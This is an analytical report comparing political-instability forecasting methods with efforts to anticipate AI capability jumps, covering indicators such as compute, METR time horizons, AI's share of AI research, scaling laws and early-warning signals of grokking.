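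They also compared their model with the best-known rival, a ten-variable model that the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin published in 2003 to explain civil wars. Its variables included income, population, terrain and oil. On the same data, a model with Fearon and Laitin's variables misclassified on average 32 onsets and 95 controls, while the four-predictor model misclassified 21 and 60. The comparison is slightly unfair because Fearon and Laitin did not design their model to forecast two years ahead, and some of their variables, such as mountainous terrain, never change. Still, the four-predictor model also did better on civil wars alone.

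The researchers then tried neural networks, flexible models that can find curves and combinations of conditions without being given them in advance. These did not do substantially better. But in 2001, King and Zeng had found that neural networks improved forecasts on the Task Force's earlier data. They combined the results of 13 small networks and ranked this approach among their most important improvements. The results may differ because the 2010 model's regime categories already captured much of what a network would otherwise have had to discover. Goldstone and colleagues cite a similar suggestion, that such categories capture the step-like patterns that networks often find.

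Simple models also have an advantage when events are rare. In King and Zeng's illustration, a researcher who makes no assumptions must estimate ten averages for one condition with ten levels, 100 for two such conditions, and ten billion for ten. A simple regression avoids this growth by assuming that each condition has the same effect whatever the others are. The assumption is probably wrong in places, but 117 onsets are too few to estimate a much more complex model.

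*Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a checklist for assessing medical prediction models, notes that statisticians often recommend at least ten events for every variable. As *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains, each estimated weight counts separately, so regime type counts as four variables. The 2010 model has about 17 events for each of its seven published weights. But the checklist also counts variables that researchers tried and dropped, and adding the 38 on the published list lowers the figure to fewer than three. The rule is only a rough guide, and *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models* (Ogundimu, Altman and Collins, 2016) argues that the number of events per variable does not by itself show whether a sample is large enough. Still, the low figure suggests that some of the model's success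 on the original cases could have come from choosing among so many variables, so the later test on the years from 1995 matters more than the fit to the original sample.

Outsiders can check much of this themselves, because Goldstone and colleagues put the data, the code and lists of correct and incorrect classifications online.

### Does factionalism already include violence?

The most serious objection to the model concerns its strongest predictor, factionalism. Vreeland (2008), in *The effect of political regime on civil war*, pointed out that Polity's coding rules describe factional competition as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent", and that in extreme cases it may take the form of rival governments or civil war. A model that predicts civil war from factionalism may therefore be relying partly on violence that has already begun. Vreeland was examining earlier research, which had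 found that countries in the middle of the Polity scale were the most prone to civil war. That relationship disappeared once the components containing the factional category were removed.

Goldstone and colleagues replied by adding measures of civil violence and protest to their model. If factionalism were only a stand-in for unrest, its effect should have shrunk once the model accounted for unrest. Neither the odds ratios nor the model's accuracy changed significantly. The researchers concluded that what mattered was polarised politics, in which groups try to exclude each other from power.

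The reply answers much of the objection, and the study's design also helps. Factionalism was measured two years before the onset, when the country still counted as stable, so the code can't simply be recording the war the model is meant to predict. But the added measures may miss some kinds of violence. They also would not correct for hindsight. If coders classify a country's politics years later, knowing that it collapsed into civil war, they may be readier to call its earlier disputes factional.

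How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the model. If election violence often precedes civil war by two years, it may be a poor explanation of the war but is still a useful warning. Forecasters need to know, though, that coders could have assigned the label at the time with the information they had then. Margalef (2026), in *A Probabilistic Measure of State Fragility*, applied machine learning to 160 countries and again found political and institutional factors to be the main predictors. But Margalef's definition of state failure includes weak institutions, so the predictors and the outcome may overlap in this model as well as in the 2010 one.

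### Turning relative odds into probabilities

Case-control sampling also makes an ordinary logistic regression overestimate the probability of breakdown, which misled the Task Force in its early reports. If a quarter of the sample consists of countries that broke down, the predicted probabilities reflect that rate and are far too high for the world, where onsets follow only about 2 percent of country-years.

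The early Task Force models did not correct for this. King (2005), in *State Failure*, a blog post on the 2001 critique, gives two examples. The Task Force reported a 72 percent chance of failure for Brazil, but its model, correctly interpreted, implied 11 percent. For Somalia, it reported 45 percent, when the correct figure was 4 percent. The Task Force had also set its cutoff for predicting failure at 26 percent, which King and Zeng calculated was really about 1.6 percent.

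The correction changes only the model's intercept, the constant term that sets the overall level of risk:

corrected intercept = fitted intercept − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

Here τ is the true share of events in the population and ȳ is their share in the sample. For the 2010 data, τ is 0.019 and ȳ is 0.25, so the part in square brackets is (0.981/0.019) × (0.25/0.75), or about 17.2. Subtracting its natural logarithm, 2.85, from the intercept divides every country's odds by 17.2. A raw probability of 50 percent means odds of 1, which become 1/17.2, or a probability of about 5.5 percent.

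| Raw probability from the sample | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 80% | 19% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 52% |

The first row is a useful check, because a country with the average risk in the sample should end up at the world's base rate. The raw figure in the last row is misleading, because it makes a breakdown look almost certain when the real chance is about even.

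The correction divides every country's odds by the same number, so it does not change their order. An official could therefore have used the uncorrected model to list the 20 most fragile states, but would have been badly misled if he had used it to compare the risk in Brazil with the cost of preparing for it.

Goldstone and colleagues took account of this in 2010. They said that the scores from their conditional model were not estimates of real risk. For further tests, they fitted an ordinary logistic regression with the same predictors and an adjustment for region, then applied King and Zeng's correction.

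Even so, some of the article's most striking results are easy to misread. In the case-control samples, where a quarter of the observations were onsets, 87 percent of the country-years that the model placed in the top tenth for risk had an onset two years later. Dividing the odds by 17.2, to adjust for how much rarer onsets are in the world at large, suggests that countries with such scores would have an onset roughly 28 percent of the time. That is still about 15 times the base rate, but most of the warnings would be false.

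### What the design would need for AI

A similar study of AI would need enough jumps, comparable models that did not jump, and measurements taken the same way before each one. AI's record has far too few jumps. The two leading candidates are the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and even these are open to dispute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that, in the data then available, progress became 1.95 times as fast from April 2024, just short of its cutoff of two for an acceleration. Its method also found accelerations in 38 percent of simulated histories in which progress never sped up.

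Two events can't support a model like the Task Force's. At ten events per weight, a model with seven weights would need 70 jumps. If about two jumps occur every three years, collecting 70 would take about a century. Even a model with a single predictor would need 15 years of data. Failures of AI products already in use are more common, so a case-control study may suit them better.

Testing many indicators on only two jumps would very likely produce a false discovery. Suppose forecasters matched each model that jumped with three that did not. A useless indicator would have a one-in-four chance of being highest for the model that jumped, and a one-in-16 chance of doing so both times. If forecasters tried 38 unrelated and useless indicators, the number on the Task Force's list of rejected variables, there would be a 91 percent chance that at least one picked out both jumps. With 117 onsets,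 a useless indicator has practically no chance of being highest every time.

Models that did not jump are easier to find. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI's data from April 2026 covered about 165 models at or near the frontier, with 1,470 benchmark results. But few would make good controls. The Task Force could compare a country that collapsed in 1969 with neighbours that stayed stable until at least 1971. After OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, its main competitors adopted the same approach within months, so hardly any frontier developer stayed unaffected long enough to be a control. For Mythos Preview, the obvious control is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was probably ahead of trend itself.

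Forecasters could give up matching and compare the two jumps with all the other models. They would then meet another problem that King and Zeng identified, which is that logistic regression underestimates the risk of rare events in small samples. In a simplified case, they approximate the error in the intercept as

(π − 0.5) / (nπ(1 − π))

where n is the number of observations and π is the average probability of an event. For the Task Force's 468 observations, a quarter of them onsets, the error is about −0.003 and hardly matters. For 165 models with two jumps it is about −0.25, which would make the estimated odds roughly 22 percent too low. King and Zeng provide a correction, but it can't make up for the lack of events.

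They also warn against choosing cases and controls in different ways. Their example is a study that takes liver cancer patients from a local hospital and healthy people from the whole country. Besides having cancer, the patients differ from the controls in having sought medical care and had the right tests. AI researchers could easily repeat this mistake. They recognised the Mythos jump partly because many organisations had tested the model closely, and a less famous model might have made a similar gain that nobody measured.

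Comparable measurements from the past are also scarce. An infant death meant the same thing in 1967 as in 1997, but AI tests seldom stay useful for more than a few years. By May 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) was already describing METR's time-horizon test as close to saturation. Testers also change their methods. Epoch AI found that OpenAI had used one version of a hacking test for models up to o3 and another from GPT-5 onwards, so Epoch had to keep the two sets of results separate. On the simulated 32-step network attack, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 28 steps in its best attempt, and Mythos Preview later completed all 32. *How good is Mythos?* could not determine whether this improvement was faster than the trend, because most of the older results were not comparable.

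The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces this problem and can help identify jumps, but forecasters also need predictors drawn from other data. If they defined a jump by the index and then predicted it from the same benchmarks, Vreeland's objection would apply again, because the predictor would already contain part of the outcome.

Developers hold many of the measurements that could be used instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests tracking the number and length of experiments that AI agents run, the share of code that AI writes, and how often AI makes mistakes. It concludes that nobody yet has real-time indicators that would warn of rapid gains, and calls for a standard set of measures that developers could report without revealing their secrets. Forecasters can't recreate consistent records for 2024, but developers could start keeping them now,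 before anyone knows which models will turn out to mark a jump.

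## Slow-moving indicators of AI capability

Regime type was the Task Force's best predictor, and anyone could look it up for almost any country and year. An equivalent for AI would be a condition that forecasters can measure regularly, that is distinct from the ability they want to predict, and that changed before earlier jumps. The main candidates are the computing power and money that go into AI models, the length of the tasks models can complete, and the share of AI research that AI does.

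In AI, these indicators would also have to help predict when a jump will happen. Regime type and infant mortality differ greatly between countries but usually change little within one country from year to year. They mainly helped the Task Force decide which of some 160 countries to watch. Everyone already knows which handful of AI companies could produce the next jump, but not when, and a condition that barely changes can't help predict the timing.

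### Computing power and money

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Using more of it has fairly regularly produced better models, and companies have to order chips and build data centres long before they can use them. Gopal Sarma and three colleagues at the research organisation RAND count compute trends and capital investment among the inputs with real predictive value in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The investment is easy to see. Developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres by February 2026, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

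It is much harder to see how much compute goes into any one model, because a company can use the same data centre to train a new model, run experiments or serve customers. Training compute also matters less on its own than it used to. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model do more calculation before it answers.

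A forecaster who relied on compute would also have missed the acceleration in Anthropic's progress in late 2025. METR examined the company's internal figures and, as Brinsa recounts, confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

Revenue might give earlier notice, since it pays for the compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Todd points out that this apparent acceleration may partly reflect Anthropic's growing share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

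The growth rate of total AI revenue can rise even when each company's growth rate stays constant. Suppose one company earns $10 million and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 million and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third. Revenue is also a weak warning sign because customers pay more for better models, so some of the growth comes after a jump in capability.

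### The length of tasks that models can complete

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a human. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes. The horizon used to double about every seven months but has more recently doubled about every four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

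Even a one-year forecast depends heavily on which of these rates continues. If a model has a horizon of five hours, its successor a year later would have a horizon of about 16 hours at the seven-month doubling rate, or 40 hours at the four-month rate.

In January 2026, the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra publicly forecast a year-end figure with a central estimate of 24 hours, set above the trend in case progress had sped up, and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that by March the forecast already felt much too conservative.

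The new estimate was very rough, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the earlier figure of five hours was exact, this range covers everything from almost no change in the two and a half months between the two models to a horizon that doubled every three weeks. Cotra attributes the uncertainty to a nearly saturated test and a shortage of very long tasks, many of which had human completion times that were guessed rather than measured.

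The test then reached its limit just as the next jump arrived. METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute also rates hacking tasks by how long a human expert would need, and its tests run into the same limit with strong models. Mythos Preview completed every step of the institute's simulated network attack, so a better model could not have got any further.

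METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that some abilities of public models were still improving exponentially, but that the models did worse on tasks that required judgement. In one such task, METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train models by trial and error on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but they can't easily do this for choosing a research direction.

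Companies' internal data also suggest that benchmark-based projections overstate what models can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these projections with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

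Naam's comparison suggests that the test and the real work didn't improve together, at least over those few months. If they had, a gap of that size would matter less, because forecasters could adjust for it.

Vreeland's objection to factionalism would apply even to a perfect measure of time horizon, because a sudden rise in the time horizon is itself a capability jump. Forecasters who extend the trend line assume there will be no jump, so the line is useful for measuring the size of a jump afterward but poor at warning of one. They might still use the time horizon to predict a narrower capability. For example, models may learn to complete long software tasks some months before they can carry out long hacking attacks. To check this, researchers would need tests of both skills that the best models haven't yet saturated.

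### AI's share of AI research

AI's share of AI research differs from the other indicators because it could cause later gains. If models take over part of the work of improving models, the next model may arrive sooner and take over more of that work. Sarma and colleagues at RAND call this share the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside AI companies.

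Early attempts to collect that evidence were weak. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how staff used Claude. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and their framing could have affected the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the model under review was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but largely because of other evidence. It asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators of AI progress.

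Later that year, METR examined Anthropic much more closely, in an assessment that ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and its analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models for its own testing.

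METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which put models the company never released on the same timeline as public ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. That reading is hard to maintain when the internal models are included.

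Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have clear instructions and gradable results. The team said that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

The public part of the case rests mainly on the faster growth in Anthropic's ECI scores. The confidence interval around METR's estimate of 1.9 times covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of models. Brinsa also notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which would make the later change look larger. METR got a lower estimate when it included other developers' models. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

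### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, while stressing how uncertain this was. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

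In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how this estimate and a mere doubling of progress could both be true, though they seem hard to reconcile. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

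The argument starts from the fact that better models come from more training compute as well as better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods in turn requires researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

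pace of improvement in methods = √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, tripling the pace requires nine times as much labour, and doubling it requires four times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but both numbers are rough, and Cotra describes the estimate as very uncertain, so the match is weak support for either.

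The calculation also depends on what happened to experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can expand its experiments without making its main training runs grow faster. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. Doubling labour alone would raise the pace by 46 percent, while doubling both would raise it by 100 percent. If both doubled, then, less than half of the speed-up would come from AI.

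The dispute also matters for early warning. If Tadepalli is right, forecasters should track experiment compute separately from training compute, and a rise in AI's share of the work would bring less acceleration unless compute rose with it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling as evidence against the strongest claims that a shortage of compute will hold research back, but still thinks one could appear later.

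### What Anthropic withheld

Outsiders can't settle the question without the evidence that Anthropic redacted, which included material on what might slow further acceleration. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and which findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

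More disclosure would have let outsiders propose other interpretations of the evidence, as King and Zeng did with the Task Force's data. It would not have removed all the doubt. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained very unsure about it.

Delays in publishing indicators are also a problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned of this on 5 November, almost four months later. Political forecasters also wait months for their statistics, but countries don't usually change much in four months. At twice its earlier pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in that time as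 it used to make in eight months.

### The share of research that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models.

This is closer to the kind of record forecasters need than a staff survey is, because a company can repeat the same rating every month. But the raters belong to the same family of models as the system they rate, and may share its blind spots. Raters may also interpret "led" differently. If a researcher chooses the question and Claude designs and runs all the experiments, one rater might say Claude led the work and another might not. Political scientists face similar problems when they code factionalism, so they publish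 their coding rules and have people code the same cases independently.

Other internal measures point in the same direction. Anthropic tested how well Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that its score against human researchers rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. Claude's share of the company's code is too high to be much use as an indicator, because it had reached 80 percent when The Next Web reported on it and can't go above 100, however much faster the research becomes.

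The share of research that Claude leads was too low to serve as a warning of the first acceleration. METR dates the faster progress from October 2025, yet Claude still led less than 1 percent of the work in February 2026. This fits METR's view that other factors mattered a great deal at first, although AI could also have been speeding up researchers for months before it led any projects.

This indicator may work better as a warning of what comes next. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The extrapolation relies on a very short record from one company, and the remaining work may be harder to automate than the first quarter was. If the share keeps rising and progress then speeds up again, forecasters will have their first real evidence that the indicator rises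 before progress accelerates, but if the pace stays the same, they will have good reason to trust it less.

### A proposed set of indicators

In a review published in April 2026, Sarma and colleagues propose watching several imperfect indicators together. They argue that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s, and they compare the monitoring they want to quantitative finance, where traders update their estimates as new data arrive. They note that large language models did most of the drafting, while the researchers directed, checked and revised the text.

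*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that outsiders monitor time horizons, scores on benchmarks that developers can't see in advance, and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. It also calls for developers to share internal measures, but recognises that none wants to go first, since competitors and regulators might use them. To address this, it suggests voluntary commitments or agreements that governments help arrange.

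The review also gives examples of triggers for reassessing plans, meaning levels at which officials should stop assuming that AI will advance slowly. The Task Force uses "trigger" differently, for an event that sets off a crisis. One of the review's triggers is AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, and another is AI having substantially automated more than half of AI research. Anthropic's 26 percent is about halfway to the second level, if "led by Claude" and "substantially automated" mean roughly the same thing. Officials would want to settle the definition of "substantially automated" before the figure gets much closer to 50 percent.

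These indicators would make a reasonable dashboard, but they are not independent. A stronger model will usually score higher on private benchmarks, complete longer tasks and impress the researchers who use it. A simultaneous rise in all three may therefore be only one piece of evidence.

Compute and spending are structural indicators by the Task Force's standard, because they make progress possible and researchers can measure them without testing a model. Time horizons and benchmark scores measure the outcome being forecast. The share of research done by AI is partly a structural indicator and partly a measure of the outcome, since it rises when models improve but may also make the next improvement come sooner.

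| Indicator | Who can see it | How often it can update | Evidence that it moves before capability gains | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute and data-centre spending | Public for total spending, mostly developers for single models | Quarterly for spending, with each model for compute | Moderate for the long-run trend; none for Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 | Structural |
| AI companies' revenue | Partly public | Quarterly or faster | Weak, because revenue also follows capability | Structural |
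| Experiment compute | Developers | Continuously | Plausible but disputed | Structural |
| Time horizons | Public for released models | With each major model | None for jumps, because it measures the gain itself | Restates the outcome |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Developers | At any time | Very weak | Partly restates the outcome |
| Share of research led by AI | Developers, who choose what to publish | Monthly or faster | None for late 2025; untested for later gains | Partly structural |

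## Signals in training and small tests that an ability is about to appear

Compute, revenue and AI's share of research are poor predictors of which abilities the next model will have. A bank, for example, needs to know whether that model will be the first that can break into its network. Researchers have looked for signs of a coming ability in existing models' test scores, in smaller models given extra training on a task, and in the inner workings of models during training.

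### Smooth loss and uneven scores

In pretraining, the first phase of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Its loss measures how poor those predictions are. Loss falls so regularly that developers can estimate it before they train a model. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula, which in simpler notation is

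loss = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training data. Researchers fit the other values to models they have already trained. Each doubling of N divides the second term by the same factor, so the curve is easy to extend to larger models.

Scores on particular tasks are much less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, went up and down, got worse, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate. Results for the same task could also differ between studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve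 in another, although both used several of the same training datasets.

### Predicting scores from other models

Forecasters who can't train their own models can use the scores of public ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected benchmark results for 77 models and found that three underlying abilities accounted for about 97 percent of the differences between them. The first, general ability, accounted for nearly 80 percent alone. The others roughly matched reasoning and programming. The researchers then predicted a model's score on a new task from its three abilities, S₁, S₂ and S₃:

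predicted score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃)</sup>)

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, but with three abilities instead of one.

They fitted the curve to the weaker models and tested it on the stronger ones. In May 2024 they also published predictions for future models, and by September they could check these against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, the most capable open model at the time. The predictions were accurate even for tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, such as unscrambling words. But some of the weaker models already did slightly better than guessing on these tasks. If every existing model scores zero, there is no way to tell from the data where the curve begins to rise.

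Developers can get more precise results by training a series of small models with the same recipe as the large one. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025), Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance used eight smaller models to predict a 70-billion-parameter model's scores on eight benchmarks. They grouped questions by how success rates changed with model size, fitted a separate curve to each group, and set aside groups with no reliable trend. Their predictions were off by 1.55 percentage points on average and 2.68 at most. Four older methods had average errors of three to five points, and one of them was off by 13 points on one benchmark. On a model with a different architecture, the new method's average error doubled to 3.11 points and its largest was 8.11.

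The questions Xu and colleagues set aside include those that small models can't yet answer, which are the most important ones for a warning system to predict. On the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, only 53 percent of the questions were predictable. To account for the rest, they used the relationship between existing models' scores on the predictable questions and their scores on the whole benchmark. This works well for a developer catching up with its rivals, but it helps less with an ability that no model has yet.

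Later researchers have reported similar accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later scores during training from its earlier ones, with an average error of 1.99 points over 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for the standard curve. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that scores on several popular benchmarks follow directly from the amount of training compute. These results are compatible with the 39 percent figure because flexible methods can fit curves that simple ones can't, and because popular benchmarks mostly test abilities that models already have to some degree.

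Forecasts for frontier models are harder, and few researchers have published any with dates. In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted benchmark scores from release dates in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They extended the trend in leading models' user ratings, then converted those ratings into benchmark scores. On past data, the typical error was about 9.5 points. They expected the best systems to reach 90 percent on the hacking benchmark Cybench in December 2026, with a 95 percent interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

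Claude Mythos Preview's perfect Cybench score dates from April 2026. Unless the model skipped many hard challenges, the milestone came at least eight months before the central estimate, at the very start of the interval. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too conservative because most of their data predated reasoning models. The interval reflected this uncertainty, but it was three years wide.

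### The part played by chance

Two models of the same size, trained in the same way, can end up with different abilities. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. When adding longer numbers than they had practised, models of the same size fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that hadn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one model of each size might have seen a sudden leap. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure.

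A similar split appeared in a real language model with 0.5 billion parameters after researchers reset its last layers and retrained it 80 times. Some copies scored near zero on a multiple-choice exam, while others scored at least the 25 percent expected from guessing. Most of the gap came from whether a copy had learned to answer in the required format, a modest ability. All the copies of a model three times larger learned it.

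A forecast should therefore give a probability, as the Task Force's did. Zhao and colleagues could estimate one by training the same model many times, but a frontier developer usually trains its largest model once.

### Fine-tuning smaller models

If every current model is only guessing at a task, forecasters have no trend in the scores to extend. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found a way round this using fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models began to succeed at a lower level of overall ability than models that saw only a few examples in their instructions, and more fine-tuning lowered that level further.

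They described the starting point as the loss L\* below which scores begin to rise:

score = floor + slope × max(L\* − loss, 0)

L\* = c + k(log n)<sup>a</sup>

Here n is the number of fine-tuning examples. The researchers fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, fitted the curve, and then reduced n to the few examples a user might put in a prompt. The resulting L\* is their forecast of when models will manage the task without fine-tuning. They fitted the curve to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it on 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

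The forecasts were accurate on all four benchmarks tested, but how far ahead they reached varied. The last column below converts that distance into time, using the estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year.

| Benchmark | Extra compute the forecast could span | Time at fivefold annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 11 months |
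| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 5 months |

According to the same source, developers also become two to six times more efficient at using compute each year. Including this gain would cut the 11 months to between five and eight. Snell and colleagues compared their results with an OpenAI forecast that spanned a thousandfold increase in compute, but OpenAI's forecast was for a task on which smaller models had already begun to improve.

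The researchers' most ambitious forecast was for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that every Llama 2 model failed almost completely. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters, so nobody can check the prediction.

The method also relies on models with the same loss having the same abilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite evidence that this holds as long as the training data stay the same, even if the architecture changes. Xu and colleagues found exceptions in which a smaller model did better on a benchmark than a larger one with equal loss. A long hacking attack combines many skills, and Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning on a single task to work less well in such cases.

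### Changes inside a model before its scores rise

The clearest examples of hidden progress come from grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. The networks saw 30 percent of the possible sums and soon got all of those right while failing on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, their accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent.

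The researchers then worked out how a finished network did the sums. It turned each number into a set of angles and added them as rotations, using five main frequencies. The researchers removed everything except those frequencies from earlier copies of the network to measure how well the general method would have worked alone. The method had been improving steadily while the visible score stayed flat. The score rose only late in training, as the memorised answers were removed.

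Nanda and colleagues had to study the finished network to find out which five frequencies to look for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this kind of research, notes that researchers typically find such measures at the end of training and then apply them to copies of the network saved earlier. A political scientist who knows which countries collapsed has the same advantage when looking for early symptoms.

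Other researchers have looked for signals that don't require knowing the answer in advance. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes a measure of curvature that starts to rise 600 to 1,600 training steps before the model generalises. According to *ILDR* (2026), the overall size of a model's parameters is less useful because it usually shifts while the model is generalising or afterwards.

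A signal that precedes grokking may also appear in models that never grok, so its false alarms matter as much as its lead time. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) reports both. The researchers tracked the probability a small model gave to the right answers on 100 fixed examples, and raised an alarm when the recent pattern became much harder than usual to fit with a simple linear model. On 17 new training runs, five of which grokked, the AUROC was 0.93. But the alarm they chose caught four of the five and also went off in six of the other 12, so four alarms in ten were right. The median lead time was 1,068 steps, with a 95 percent interval from 142 to 2,426. On another group of runs, the same alarm missed every run that grokked.

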